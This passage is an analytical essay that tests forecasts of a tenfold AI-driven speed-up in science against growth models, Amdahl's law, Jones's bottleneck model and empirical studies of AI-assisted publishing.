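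Clinical trials are the most obvious part of the routine work that might not speed up. Amodei thinks they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The statistics support this, since a drug with three times the effect needs roughly a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he expects very effective drugs could take about a year each, with many in development at once. Fast trials work best for diseases that respond quickly to treatment. Amodei predicts a doubling of the human lifespan, but he notes that a study to confirm it may take longer than the five to ten years.

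### How Amodei has restated the forecast

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is mainly about the dangers of powerful AI, but it also describes how capable such AI could be. Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who think ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought such AI might be only one or two years away, partly because AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models.

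At an Anthropic event in San Francisco on 30 June 2026, he was more cautious. He said that he did not expect the compression of science within the next two years but that it might happen a decade from now, according to a Fast Company report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat. This is consistent with the January essay, in which the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, quotes him at the same event: "I can't be confident, because we don't know the future, but I'm optimistic."

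The drug developers who shared the stage expected less. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, thought AI could cut the time between choosing a drug candidate and finishing development from 12 years to seven or eight, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Developing each drug would then be about 1.6 times as fast, although the number of drugs developed could rise by a larger factor.

Amodei has not lowered his tenfold forecast. In August he repeated it for biology, as Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reported. In November he applied it to science and medicine together, according to Expansión's *La IA “te necesita”* (2026), but added that results so far were preliminary and that experiments and trials take time. These statements add no new argument for the factor of ten, so the case for it still depends on his 2024 essay.

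### How fast AI research effort is growing

MacAskill and Moorhouse support their forecast with much more arithmetic. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. This effort grows because companies install about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI models each year, and because the models become cheaper to run. The price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell 500-fold in less than three years, or roughly tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers of the same quality each year.

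The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. If AI effort grows 25-fold a year, that is growth of 2,400%, so MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is growing 600 times faster than human effort. This compares growth rates, not amounts, and something very small can grow 25-fold for several years and still add little to the total. So they start their decade at parity, when AI contributes as much to research as a second set of all the world's human researchers would. From then on, total effort grows rapidly along with AI effort.

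They consider 25-fold an underestimate, because developers can use the same gains to build smarter AI instead of more copies, and a few excellent researchers may achieve more than a crowd of average ones. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before electricity and other limits stopped the growth. Better algorithms could take progress further, especially if AI began to improve its own software. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave roughly even odds that this feedback would make progress accelerate. They also saw plenty of room for improvement, since language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person uses by adulthood.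 Their two scenarios for the decade after parity are as follows.

| Source of growth | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2× a year (1,000-fold in total) |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× a year (10,000-fold) | 5× a year (10 million-fold) |
| Computing power for running models | 2× a year (1,000-fold) | 2.5× a year (10,000-fold) |
| AI research effort | 5× a year (10 million-fold) | 25× a year (100 trillion-fold) |

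In the conservative scenario, power shortages have already stopped the growth of training runs, AI's improvements to its own software don't speed up further improvements, and the remaining trends are about 30% slower than in 2025.

### From effort to progress

To turn effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached:

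growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by total factor productivity, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The duplication effect, λ, is 0.75, so doubling effort raises the growth rate by only 68%. The depletion effect, β, is 2.4, based on estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Each doubling of the technology level therefore cuts the growth rate to about a fifth, unless effort increases.

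Growth stays steady when rising effort exactly offsets depletion, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. With λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, if effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which is the normal rate.

A tenfold speed-up means growth of 12.5% a year. Reaching that rate at once requires multiplying effort by 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. If effort then stayed at its new level, depletion would soon slow growth, and the decade would bring only about 46 years' worth of progress. Holding the rate at 12.5% requires effort to keep growing ten times as fast as usual, by 40% a year, which multiplies it by 1.4^10, or about 29, over the decade. The total increase is 21.5 × 29, or about 620-fold.

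Research effort would grow over time rather than jump 21.5-fold on the first day. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, if it grew steadily, it would have to double roughly every year to produce a tenfold speed-up, which is about a thousandfold growth in a decade. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-millionfold. They calculate that technology would then end the decade at about 50 times its starting level, equivalent to more than 300 years of normal progress.

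Those results seem to come from advancing the equation one year at a time, which slightly exaggerates progress when effort grows this fast. Solving it continuously gives a required increase in effort of about 2,700-fold, and about 280 years of progress from a ten-million-fold increase. The correction makes little difference because an increase in the millions still far exceeds the requirement.

The same equation gives a rough check on Amodei's number. Suppose his 50 million geniuses all did research, worked ten times as fast as people and were otherwise no better than ordinary researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the number of human researchers at about ten million, so total effort would be 51 times the present level. Over ten years at that level, the equation would give about 64 years of progress, again within Amodei's range of 50 to 100. But this assumes there would be enough laboratories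 for 50 million extra researchers.

### Adding laboratories

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that research also needs physical inputs, which include manual work and equipment. In a second version of the model, they split research effort into cognitive labour, with a weight of 0.7, and physical inputs, with a weight of 0.3. They chose these weights because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development in American data.

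If physical inputs do not grow, the initial jump in thinking has to be 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and thinking then has to grow by 57% a year instead of 40%. Together, these changes raise the total increase required over the decade from 620-fold to roughly 7,400-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a further factor of ten on top of their thousandfold requirement, which brings it to 10,000-fold, more than the increase needed here.

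However, this kind of equation, which economists call Cobb–Douglas, optimistically assumes that thinking can replace physical inputs without limit, though at an ever worse rate. Enough extra thought could then make progress arbitrarily fast, even if nobody ever built another laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse give separate reasons for expecting AI to get more out of each experiment and to replace some with simulations. They also expect robots to expand the physical inputs. But if some experiments are indispensable and slow, the equation can't represent that limit, even with less favourable weights than 0.7 and 0.3.

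A footnote to the paper describes a harsher version, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Phil Trammell. In this version AI researchers take on the tasks that they can do side by side first. As their numbers grow, such tasks run out, until extra researchers can do almost nothing except wait for experiments that have to happen in sequence. The growth rate then depends on the logarithm of effort:

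growth rate of A = c × ln S

In the original equation, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the growth rate by about 5.6. Trammell's version uses a logarithm, so each tenfold increase only adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Its constants are set so that a small increase in effort today has the same effect in both equations, and the two differ noticeably only when effort is far from its present level. A ten-million-fold increase gives growth of 19.6% a year, about 13 times the normal rate of 1.5% that this version assumes. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear" on this version, particularly since the version leaves out depletion.

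They could have conceded more, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade, when effort has risen ten-million-fold. If effort grows fivefold each year, growth over the decade averages about seven times the normal rate, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress. The table compares the versions assuming that effort grows steadily and the equations are solved continuously.

| Version of the model | Increase in AI effort needed for a century in a decade | Progress from a ten-million-fold increase |
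|---|---|---|
| Basic equation | about 2,700-fold | about 280 years |
| Stronger duplication (λ = 0.5) | about 26,000-fold | about 220 years |
| Thinking weighted 0.7, physical inputs fixed | about 80,000-fold | about 170 years |
| Logarithmic returns, no depletion | about 26 billion-fold | about 70 years |

The second row matters because nobody has measured λ well. Data on past growth in research effort and technology mainly constrain the ratio of β to λ, so a lower λ goes with a lower β (here 1.6). MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that λ is above 0.5, and work suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication effect comes from a decline in researchers' average ability as the profession grows. Adding copies of an AI would not lower average ability, so λ for AI might be closer to 1.

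As the table shows, the conclusion survives large changes in the parameters but not a change from a power of effort to its logarithm.

### How far the model can be trusted

Bloom and colleagues estimated that the effective number of researchers rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, a little more than four doublings, while the rate of technological progress stayed about the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse take parameters that fit this period and apply them to a ten-million-fold increase, or 23 doublings. The first few doublings after parity would be similar in scale to the 1930–2020 increase, but the basic equation needs more than 11 to produce a century of progress, and most of those are beyond the range of the data.

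The logarithmic version does not fit the historical record. With its constants set as above, it gives no progress when effort is about a quarter of today's level, but effort was that low roughly 35 years ago, when technology was plainly advancing. Returns might still begin to flatten logarithmically once AI had multiplied effort far beyond anything yet seen. The record is therefore some evidence for the more optimistic curve, but only near the level of effort that people have already reached.

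The estimate of how fast AI effort will grow also has a weak step. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat every gain in training efficiency as an equal gain in the number of AI researchers companies can run. The fall in prices supports this, but a technical result they cite in a footnote implies that halving the cost of running a model takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency, not a twofold one. In that case, the 10,000-fold improvement in algorithms in the conservative scenario would allow only 100 times as many AI researchers, and total effort would rise 100,000-fold instead of ten-million-fold. The basic equation would still give nearly 180 years of progress. With physical inputs fixed, it would give just over 100, which leaves no margin for anything else to go wrong.

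*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also contains a slip that makes the margin look larger than it is. Its table and calculation both give a ten-million-fold increase in the conservative scenario, but when MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effort needed with the effort available, they write "ten billion-fold". The web version still had the larger number in August 2026, though its concluding section mentions growth by "another millionfold". The requirement is 10,000-fold, so ten billion would be a million times more than necessary, and ten million is a thousand times more. Either would be enough if the power-law equation is right. The slip matters more under the logarithmic version, where ten billion would bring about 96 years of progress in the decade and ten million only 70.

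That web version is more cautious in other respects. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that scaling up AI models could plausibly bring much less impressive gains than before, and they do not assume that most AI will work on research. Even after allowing for experiments and equipment, they still think it more likely than not that a decade will bring a century's worth of technological progress, or far more. They add that this decade might begin a few years after parity if new research takes time to affect technology.

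All these numbers depend on the assumption that AI effort can replace human effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI effort by what it contributes, but they calculate its growth from computing power and efficiency. The two measures match only if the 25 copies that replace one AI researcher a year later contribute 25 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the assumption reasonable and acknowledge that "there is room for disagreement". It is true by definition at parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers do. It could fail after a ten-million-fold increase in the number of copies if some of the work still needs a person, because the copies could finish everything else and then have to wait.

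## The case that tasks AI cannot do would cap the speed-up

If AI researchers have to wait for people to finish some of the work, adding more AI researchers won't help. The pace of science then depends on how much of the work people still have to do.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers faced this problem in the 1960s, when some wanted to build faster machines by linking many processors. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, objected that part of the work in any program has to happen in sequence. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were "housekeeping", or managing data rather than calculating. He thought engineers might halve that share but would be very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Extra processors could therefore make a computer at most about five to seven times as fast.

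His paper has no equations, but other people turned its reasoning into what computer scientists now call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes *N* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI cannot shorten ten of them. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the project takes just under 11 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Even with infinitely fast AI, the project takes ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed ten. By this arithmetic, a century of progress in a decade is possible only if the work AI cannot shorten is at most a tenth of the total. If it is a fifth, the speed-up cannot exceed five.

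The law's weak point is that it assumes the work is fixed. Amdahl himself remarked that it is always hard to foresee how engineers will get past the current bottlenecks, but that they had got past each one so far. Two decades later, *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Gustafson tested three programs in which between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential. The law allowed speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 for these programs, but he reported speed-ups of more than 1,000.

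He got them by giving the machine much bigger problems, such as simulations with finer grids, and comparing its time with the time one processor would have needed for the same problem. The sequential part hardly grew with the size of the problem, so it became a negligible fraction of the total.

Scientists could do something similar by asking bigger questions instead of finishing the same projects sooner. A person might need a week to choose a question whether AI then runs ten analyses or ten thousand. But this only helps if the amount of human work stays roughly constant as the project grows. If somebody has to check all ten thousand analyses, the human work grows too and again limits the speed-up.

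### Research as a set of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones built a more detailed model of the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a large number of tasks, such as framing a question, collecting data or testing a prototype. Machines already do some of these tasks, and he counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines along with AI. In his model, AI's effect on progress depends on how many of the tasks machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

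Bottleneck strength is a number, θ (theta), that determines how the results of separate tasks combine into overall progress. If one of two equally important tasks becomes a million times more productive while the other stays the same, overall progress rises 500,000-fold at θ = 1 (the ordinary average), 1,000-fold at θ = 0 (the geometric mean), and twofold at θ = −1 (the harmonic mean). The further θ falls below zero, the more progress depends on the least productive task.

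Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for thinking and laboratories corresponds to θ = 0, so it sets no limit on the speed-up. Jones assumes θ is below zero, which implies a limit.

He also assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between machines and people as well as possible. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they do, the rate of progress would multiply by

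ceiling = [*h*(1 − *s*)]^((1 − θ)/θ)

Here *h* is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people would still have to do, and *s* is the share of research spending not spent on labour, about one-third. So *h*(1 − *s*) is the share of today's spending that pays for work people would still do.

At θ = −1 the exponent is −2, which puts the ceiling at 2.25. To see why, suppose AI takes over no new tasks from people, but everything machines already do becomes instant and free. People's work accounts for two-thirds of the total, so eliminating the rest makes research 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then use the savings to employ 1.5 times as many people, which makes the remaining work 1.5 times as fast again. The combined speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

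If AI also takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, the ceiling rises to 4. If it takes over 90% of them, the ceiling is 225. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of those tasks (*h* below about 0.47).

The more research tasks AI can do, the less productive it needs to be at each one to achieve a given speed-up. Jones supposes that machines now do half of all research tasks. If people kept 40% of their present tasks, a tenfold speed-up would require machines to become about 100 times as productive as they are today. If people kept only 20%, machines would need to become about ten times as productive. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Applying this to Amodei's "country of geniuses", he finds that if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer, even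 countless geniuses would not make research ten times as fast.

A large speed-up would require machines to be more productive as well as able to do more tasks. If machines took over every task but were on average no more productive than today's machines are at their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast.

### What the ceiling leaves out

In one respect these ceilings are too high. They assume better AI could make all non-labour spending infinitely productive, but much of that money pays for buildings, materials and instruments. Jones calculates that if AI did only half of the non-labour tasks and took over no tasks from people, the ceiling would be 1.44 instead of 2.25.

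He thinks even a speed-up of that size would be historic. It would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and living standards would then rise about 50-fold in 150 years.

In another respect the ceilings are too low, because they apply to a fixed research budget. In the model, progress rises in proportion to spending, so seven times the budget would turn a speed-up of 1.44 into one of about ten. Research takes roughly 3% of the economy, so seven times as much would take about a fifth. That is affordable in principle, but the tenfold speed-up would require laboratories to find seven times as many people and instruments without paying more for each.

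The ceilings also describe only the initial jump in the rate of progress. Jones expects later gains to be smaller in fields where each advance makes the next one harder.

Jones, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, expects much larger gains from AI in fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics, than in fields where experiments are a large part of it, such as drug development.

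### How strong the bottlenecks are

Jones's main evidence for θ near −1 is a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields from differences between the people in research teams. The estimate was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. A team's success therefore depended more on its weaker members than it would under an ordinary average.

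Jones also argues from informal evidence that when an enormous improvement in an important task has little effect on a field, other tasks must be limiting its progress. Inverting the matrix for one large regression, a standard statistical calculation in economics, would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Yet economists' understanding of the economy has not improved at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes vastly outperform the human eye, but the sciences that use them have not sped up in proportion. AlphaFold transformed the prediction of protein structures without making drug design as a whole much faster.

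These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist, but they can't show how strong those bottlenecks are. Suppose regression calculations accounted for 5% of research spending in economics before computers made them five million times faster. Progress in economics would then have sped up by 11% if θ is −1 and by 28% if θ is −0.25. Even at θ = 0, where there is no ceiling, the rate of progress would only have about doubled. Nobody measures progress in economics precisely enough to tell an 11% speed-up from a 28% one.

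The study of teams has a different limitation, since it compares people with other people, not with machines. Jones acknowledges this and argues that the same principles apply, but they may not apply exactly. A weak colleague can introduce mistakes that ruin everybody else's work, while a slow task only delays it. The differences between researchers are also tiny compared with those between people and the machines in Jones's thought experiments.

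*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates how easily research capital, such as equipment, can replace research labour. It uses American data from 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the measure of new ideas. Its preferred estimates of the elasticity of substitution are between 0.7 and 0.8, so if labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to capital, laboratories raise their ratio of capital to labour by 7–8%. The corresponding values of θ are between about −0.43 and −0.25. These estimates support Jones's view that machines and people complement each other, but they imply weaker bottlenecks. With no further automation, Jones's formula would then give a ceiling of roughly 4 to 8 instead of 2.25.

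This evidence is shaky too. When Growiec and colleagues used simpler assumptions about how productivity changed over time, their estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.74 to 2.5, and an elasticity above 1 would mean there is no ceiling. They also built their measure of research capital from official figures for investment in research and development, which include researchers' pay, so it only roughly measures equipment.

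The table shows how the ceiling depends on θ. The last column is the extreme case in which no task can make up for another at all.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | θ = −0.43 | θ = −1 | No substitution (θ = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 8,300 | 225 | 15 |
| Share needed for a tenfold speed-up | 25% | 53% | 85% |

The 8,300 can't be taken literally, because it extends an estimate from fifty years of ordinary research to infinitely productive machines. The last column is more useful, and shows that even with the strongest possible bottlenecks, a tenfold speed-up is possible once AI can do 85% of what human researchers do now, if equipment also improves. If AI takes over between a quarter and 85% of human tasks, whether a tenfold speed-up is possible depends on θ. Above 85%, θ affects how far beyond tenfold the speed-up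 could go.

### When some fields stay slow

Jones calls a further obstacle the "double bottleneck". Even if AI overcame the bottlenecks within many fields, the remaining fields could still limit the gains, because people need the products of all fields together. He cites the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that industries where productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of the economy, because everything else gets cheaper. Similarly, somebody who can no longer die of cancer can still die of heart disease or dementia, so a large increase in lifespan needs progress against many diseases.

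In contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that overall progress at a given time is the average across fields, and that the slowest fields don't constrain it. They therefore think a century of progress in a decade is possible even if medicine doesn't advance.

An example shows how much the disagreement matters. Suppose half of the economy gets 300 years of technological progress in a decade and the other half gets the usual ten, for an average of 155 years. The fast half's products would become almost free, while the slow half's would become only 12% cheaper. If people kept buying both in fixed proportions, their combined purchases would still cost about 45% of what they did before. Productivity would have risen 2.2-fold, which is about 64 years of normal growth. That is more than six times the usual pace, but far below the 155-year average.

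People don't buy things in fixed proportions. When computing became cheap, they used far more of it and found new uses for it, but they didn't eat a hundred times as much when food became cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that productivity gains can cause an industry to shrink, as happened to farming, so average rates of progress don't translate directly into productivity growth. Their own calculations use productivity as the measure, so Jones's objection weakens their argument about technology as a whole.

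The argument that tasks AI cannot do would cap the speed-up is much weaker against a claim about scientific knowledge. A new theorem is still an advance even if hospitals haven't changed, and an average across fields seems a reasonable way to measure how much scientists have learned. The argument has more force where one science depends on another. For example, biologists who need a better microscope may have to wait for physicists and engineers to build it.

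### Whether insight has to stay human

In Jones's model, any kind of task could be the bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) proposes a specific one, human judgement. Liang divides a task into many small decisions. Some are routine, because the AI can work out what its user wants. Others are novel, and a person has to say what the right outcome would be. People also have to check the AI's work and correct its mistakes. All this human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, even with a better AI. In Liang's simulations of tasks in which 30% of the decisions were novel, a much more capable AI cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the size of the task still doubled the total human effort.

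If this is right, scientists couldn't get around Amdahl's law by taking on bigger problems, as Gustafson did, because the human part would grow with the problem. Liang admits, however, that the result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

The result also matters less for the speed-up than it seems to, because the limit depends on how much human effort each decision takes. Suppose a person has to check an AI's work often enough to keep at least an 80% chance that everything since the last check is correct. Liang's formula then requires a check every 22 steps if the AI gets each step right 99% of the time, and every 223 steps if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. The number of checks is proportional to the length of the task in both cases, but the more reliable AI needs about a tenth as many. If checking is what limits the speed-up, that would raise the limit about tenfold.

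Liang also models teams, and finds that AI may help them less than it helps individuals, because each person's AI produces more output that everyone else has to combine with their own. In one example, AI cuts the basic human work on a project to a tenth, but the project still takes 55% as long as before, even after the team shrinks from 100 people to the new optimum of 18. This result depends on people combining the work themselves, which a capable AI might do for them.

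Liang then uses the model to explain Amodei's forecast of a century of biology in a decade. If about 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is a chain of insights that must come one after another, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of ten, which matches the forecast. But Liang assumes the 90–10 split rather than measuring it. Amodei's own reasoning is also nearly the opposite, since he expects the major insights themselves to come ten times as often, whereas Liang expects everything except the insights to speed up.

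Liang's limit holds only if insights must come one after another and must keep coming from people. They probably must come in order to some extent, since many discoveries depend on understanding earlier ones, although Amodei thinks many of the major ones in biology are independent. But Liang accepts that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's chain of insights in a few days. Any experiment needed between one insight and the next would still take time.

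The assumption that insight will remain a human task is harder to defend. Liang expected AI to be mediocre at the frontier of knowledge, but within nine months it had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Liang had, however, named mathematics as a field where AI might escape the bottleneck, because a computer can check a proof without human judgement. In most other sciences, somebody has to run an experiment or use expert judgement to test an idea. Superintelligence would by definition have better judgement than people, but it might not be able to run experiments any faster.

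Liang's definition of novelty also seems to suit product design better than science. A decision is novel if the AI can't predict what the person wants, and people who commission an app often discover what they want only when they see it. But whether a drug shrinks tumours doesn't depend on what anybody wants. People would still have to decide which questions matter to them and which risks to accept, but it's hard to see why a thousand times as many experiments would need a thousand times as many of those decisions. Liang also notes that the model excludes AI that pursues its own goals, and that the share of work that is novel shrinks as AI gains experience.

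### Which tasks would be left

If superintelligence can do practically all cognitive tasks, people will be left with only the physical research tasks and any others they choose to keep, such as approving trials on patients. The crucial number is *h*, the share of today's research tasks that would remain with people, and nobody has measured it for science as a whole.

Jones suggests estimating *h* field by field, by breaking real projects into tasks and testing AI on each one. PaperBench, a 2025 test, does this for machine learning by splitting the replication of 20 research papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI at the time could do 21% of them, and AI has improved a great deal since then. But replicating a paper doesn't include choosing what to study, and machine learning needs little manual work, so even a perfect score would be almost no help in estimating *h* for chemistry.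 Jones also warns against averaging test scores in the usual way when bottlenecks are strong, since a rocket with 95% of its design correct can still fail.

The tasks can also change, whereas Jones's model has a fixed list on which every task is necessary. A new method sometimes makes a task unnecessary, as when a biologist uses a predicted protein structure instead of spending months determining one in the laboratory. New tools can also create work. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that computers radically improved key tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the important ones. So *h* could be smaller or larger than a list of today's tasks suggests.

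The larger ceilings also depend on people changing jobs. If AI took over 90% of human tasks, reaching the ceiling of 225 at θ = −1 would require the whole present research workforce, plus half as many people again, to move into the remaining tenth. Each of those tasks would then have 15 times as many people working on it. If the number of people on those tasks couldn't grow, the ceiling would be 15. Some steps, such as growing a cell culture, wouldn't go faster however many people joined in.

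If robots could do the remaining physical work, *h* would approach zero, and the formula's ceiling would rise without limit. This is the main reason Jones's argument doesn't refute the claim about superintelligence. His low ceilings apply to AI that leaves much of research to people, and superintelligence with good robots would leave them very little.

But in the formula, instruments, materials and buildings still become infinitely productive along with everything else. Suppose instead that machines did all the human work instantly and for free, while everything else research pays for stayed as productive and expensive as it is today. Research on the same budget would then go at most nine times as fast at θ = −1, and at most about 39 times as fast at θ = −0.43. These limits rise in proportion as equipment gets cheaper, so they would double to 18 and 78 if robots could also build laboratories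 and instruments at half the present cost.

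## The case that more research output would not mean more progress

Even if AI and robots could do every research task, ten times as much research might not bring ten times as much progress. Scientists publish far more than they did a century ago, but science has not obviously sped up to match. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is likely to widen this gap between output and progress, and might even slow science.

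### Lanes and toll booths

Narayanan and Kapoor use "production" for countable output, such as papers, and "progress" for breakthroughs in understanding. For example, geologists once tried to explain mountains by the cooling of the Earth, and no number of papers in that tradition would have achieved what the theory of moving continents did. According to the figures they collect, the rate of publication rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, and the seven countries that spend most on research quadrupled their spending between 2000 and 2021. They argue that progress has meanwhile stayed constant or slowed.

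Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the push to produce research faster to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. One likely bottleneck is the attention of other scientists, who can read only so many papers a year. When a field publishes too many, its members rely on papers that are already well known and can easily miss an unusual idea. Authors who know this choose safer projects. Universities reinforce the habit by counting papers when they hire and promote.

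The toll-booth comparison implies only that extra output would be useless. Extra output would do harm only if weak papers also made good ones harder to find. Suppose the researchers in a field have time to read 1,000 papers a year and choose them at random. The last column assumes that they also have an AI filter that removes 90% of the weak papers and none of the good ones.

| Papers published | Good papers among them | Good papers read, no filter | Good papers read, with filter |
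|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 4,000, same mix | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| 4,000, all the extra ones weak | 100 | 25 | 100 |

If nothing filters the good papers from the weak ones, doubling the number of papers gains nothing at best and halves progress at worst. With such a filter, it doubles progress if the extra papers are as good as the old ones, and does no harm if they are all weak. So the number of papers AI writes matters less than whether it can also pick out the good ones.

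The evidence that progress has stalled is weaker than the evidence that papers have multiplied. Part of the evidence for a stall is that Nobel Prizes now go to older work. In 1970, about 90% of the prize-winning discoveries had been published within the preceding 20 years, but by 2015 only half had. Narayanan and Kapoor read this as a sign either that great discoveries are coming more slowly or that recognition takes longer. But faster progress could produce the same figures, because the number of prizes each year is more or less fixed and more discoveries worthy of one would mean a longer wait. Another measure uses citations to identify papers that "disrupt" their field, but AlphaFold does not qualify as disruptive by that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such flaws. They think progress has very clearly declined relative to money and researchers, but they are less sure what has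 happened to progress as a whole.

Progress relative to effort could also decline because the easier discoveries have already been made. In that case, progress would have slowed without the extra researchers. If overproduction caused the decline, some of their papers hindered progress. Historical totals can't distinguish the two explanations, because both fit a growing workforce and a steady pace of progress.

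### What happened when scientists adopted AI

Comparing scientists who use AI with scientists who don't gives more direct evidence. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI methods, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

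To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a second language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the diameter of the region covered by a sample of papers. This diameter was typically 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Researchers following up AI papers also engaged with each other's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data.

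The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole could hardly have narrowed by that much. A narrower field also isn't necessarily a slower one, if its members have concentrated on the most fruitful questions. Scientists who used AI had three times the output of those who didn't, and their advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. But ambitious or well-funded scientists may still have been quicker to adopt AI.

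Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play only a small part in those data. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined their use in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To detect AI use, the researchers had a language model rewrite older abstracts, learned which words it favoured, and looked for the same pattern in new abstracts. They then compared authors' output before and after their first paper with signs of AI help, using similar authors who had not adopted AI as a control group.

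Adopters posted 36% more manuscripts on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gain was as high as 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English. That helps the researchers, but it doesn't mean they discovered 36–60% more.

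Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good prose had stopped being a sign of good research. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but with a lower chance among papers written with it. Publication by June 2024 is a rough test of quality, since some of the preprints were only a few months old, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Readers have therefore lost a quick way to judge which papers are worth reading, just as the number of papers is rising.

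Authors who adopted language models cited more books, newer work and less famous papers than before, which is the opposite of Hao and colleagues' result on breadth. Both results may be right about different tools, since language models help people search the literature, whereas the older AI methods need large datasets.

By 2026 the number of papers had become a practical problem for the repositories. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October arXiv would temporarily limit how many papers each person could submit while it improved its moderation. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and nearly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. The Insider (2026) reported that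 the limit is two papers a month and that rejected papers count towards it because they also take up moderators' time. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small share of authors sends many poor papers.

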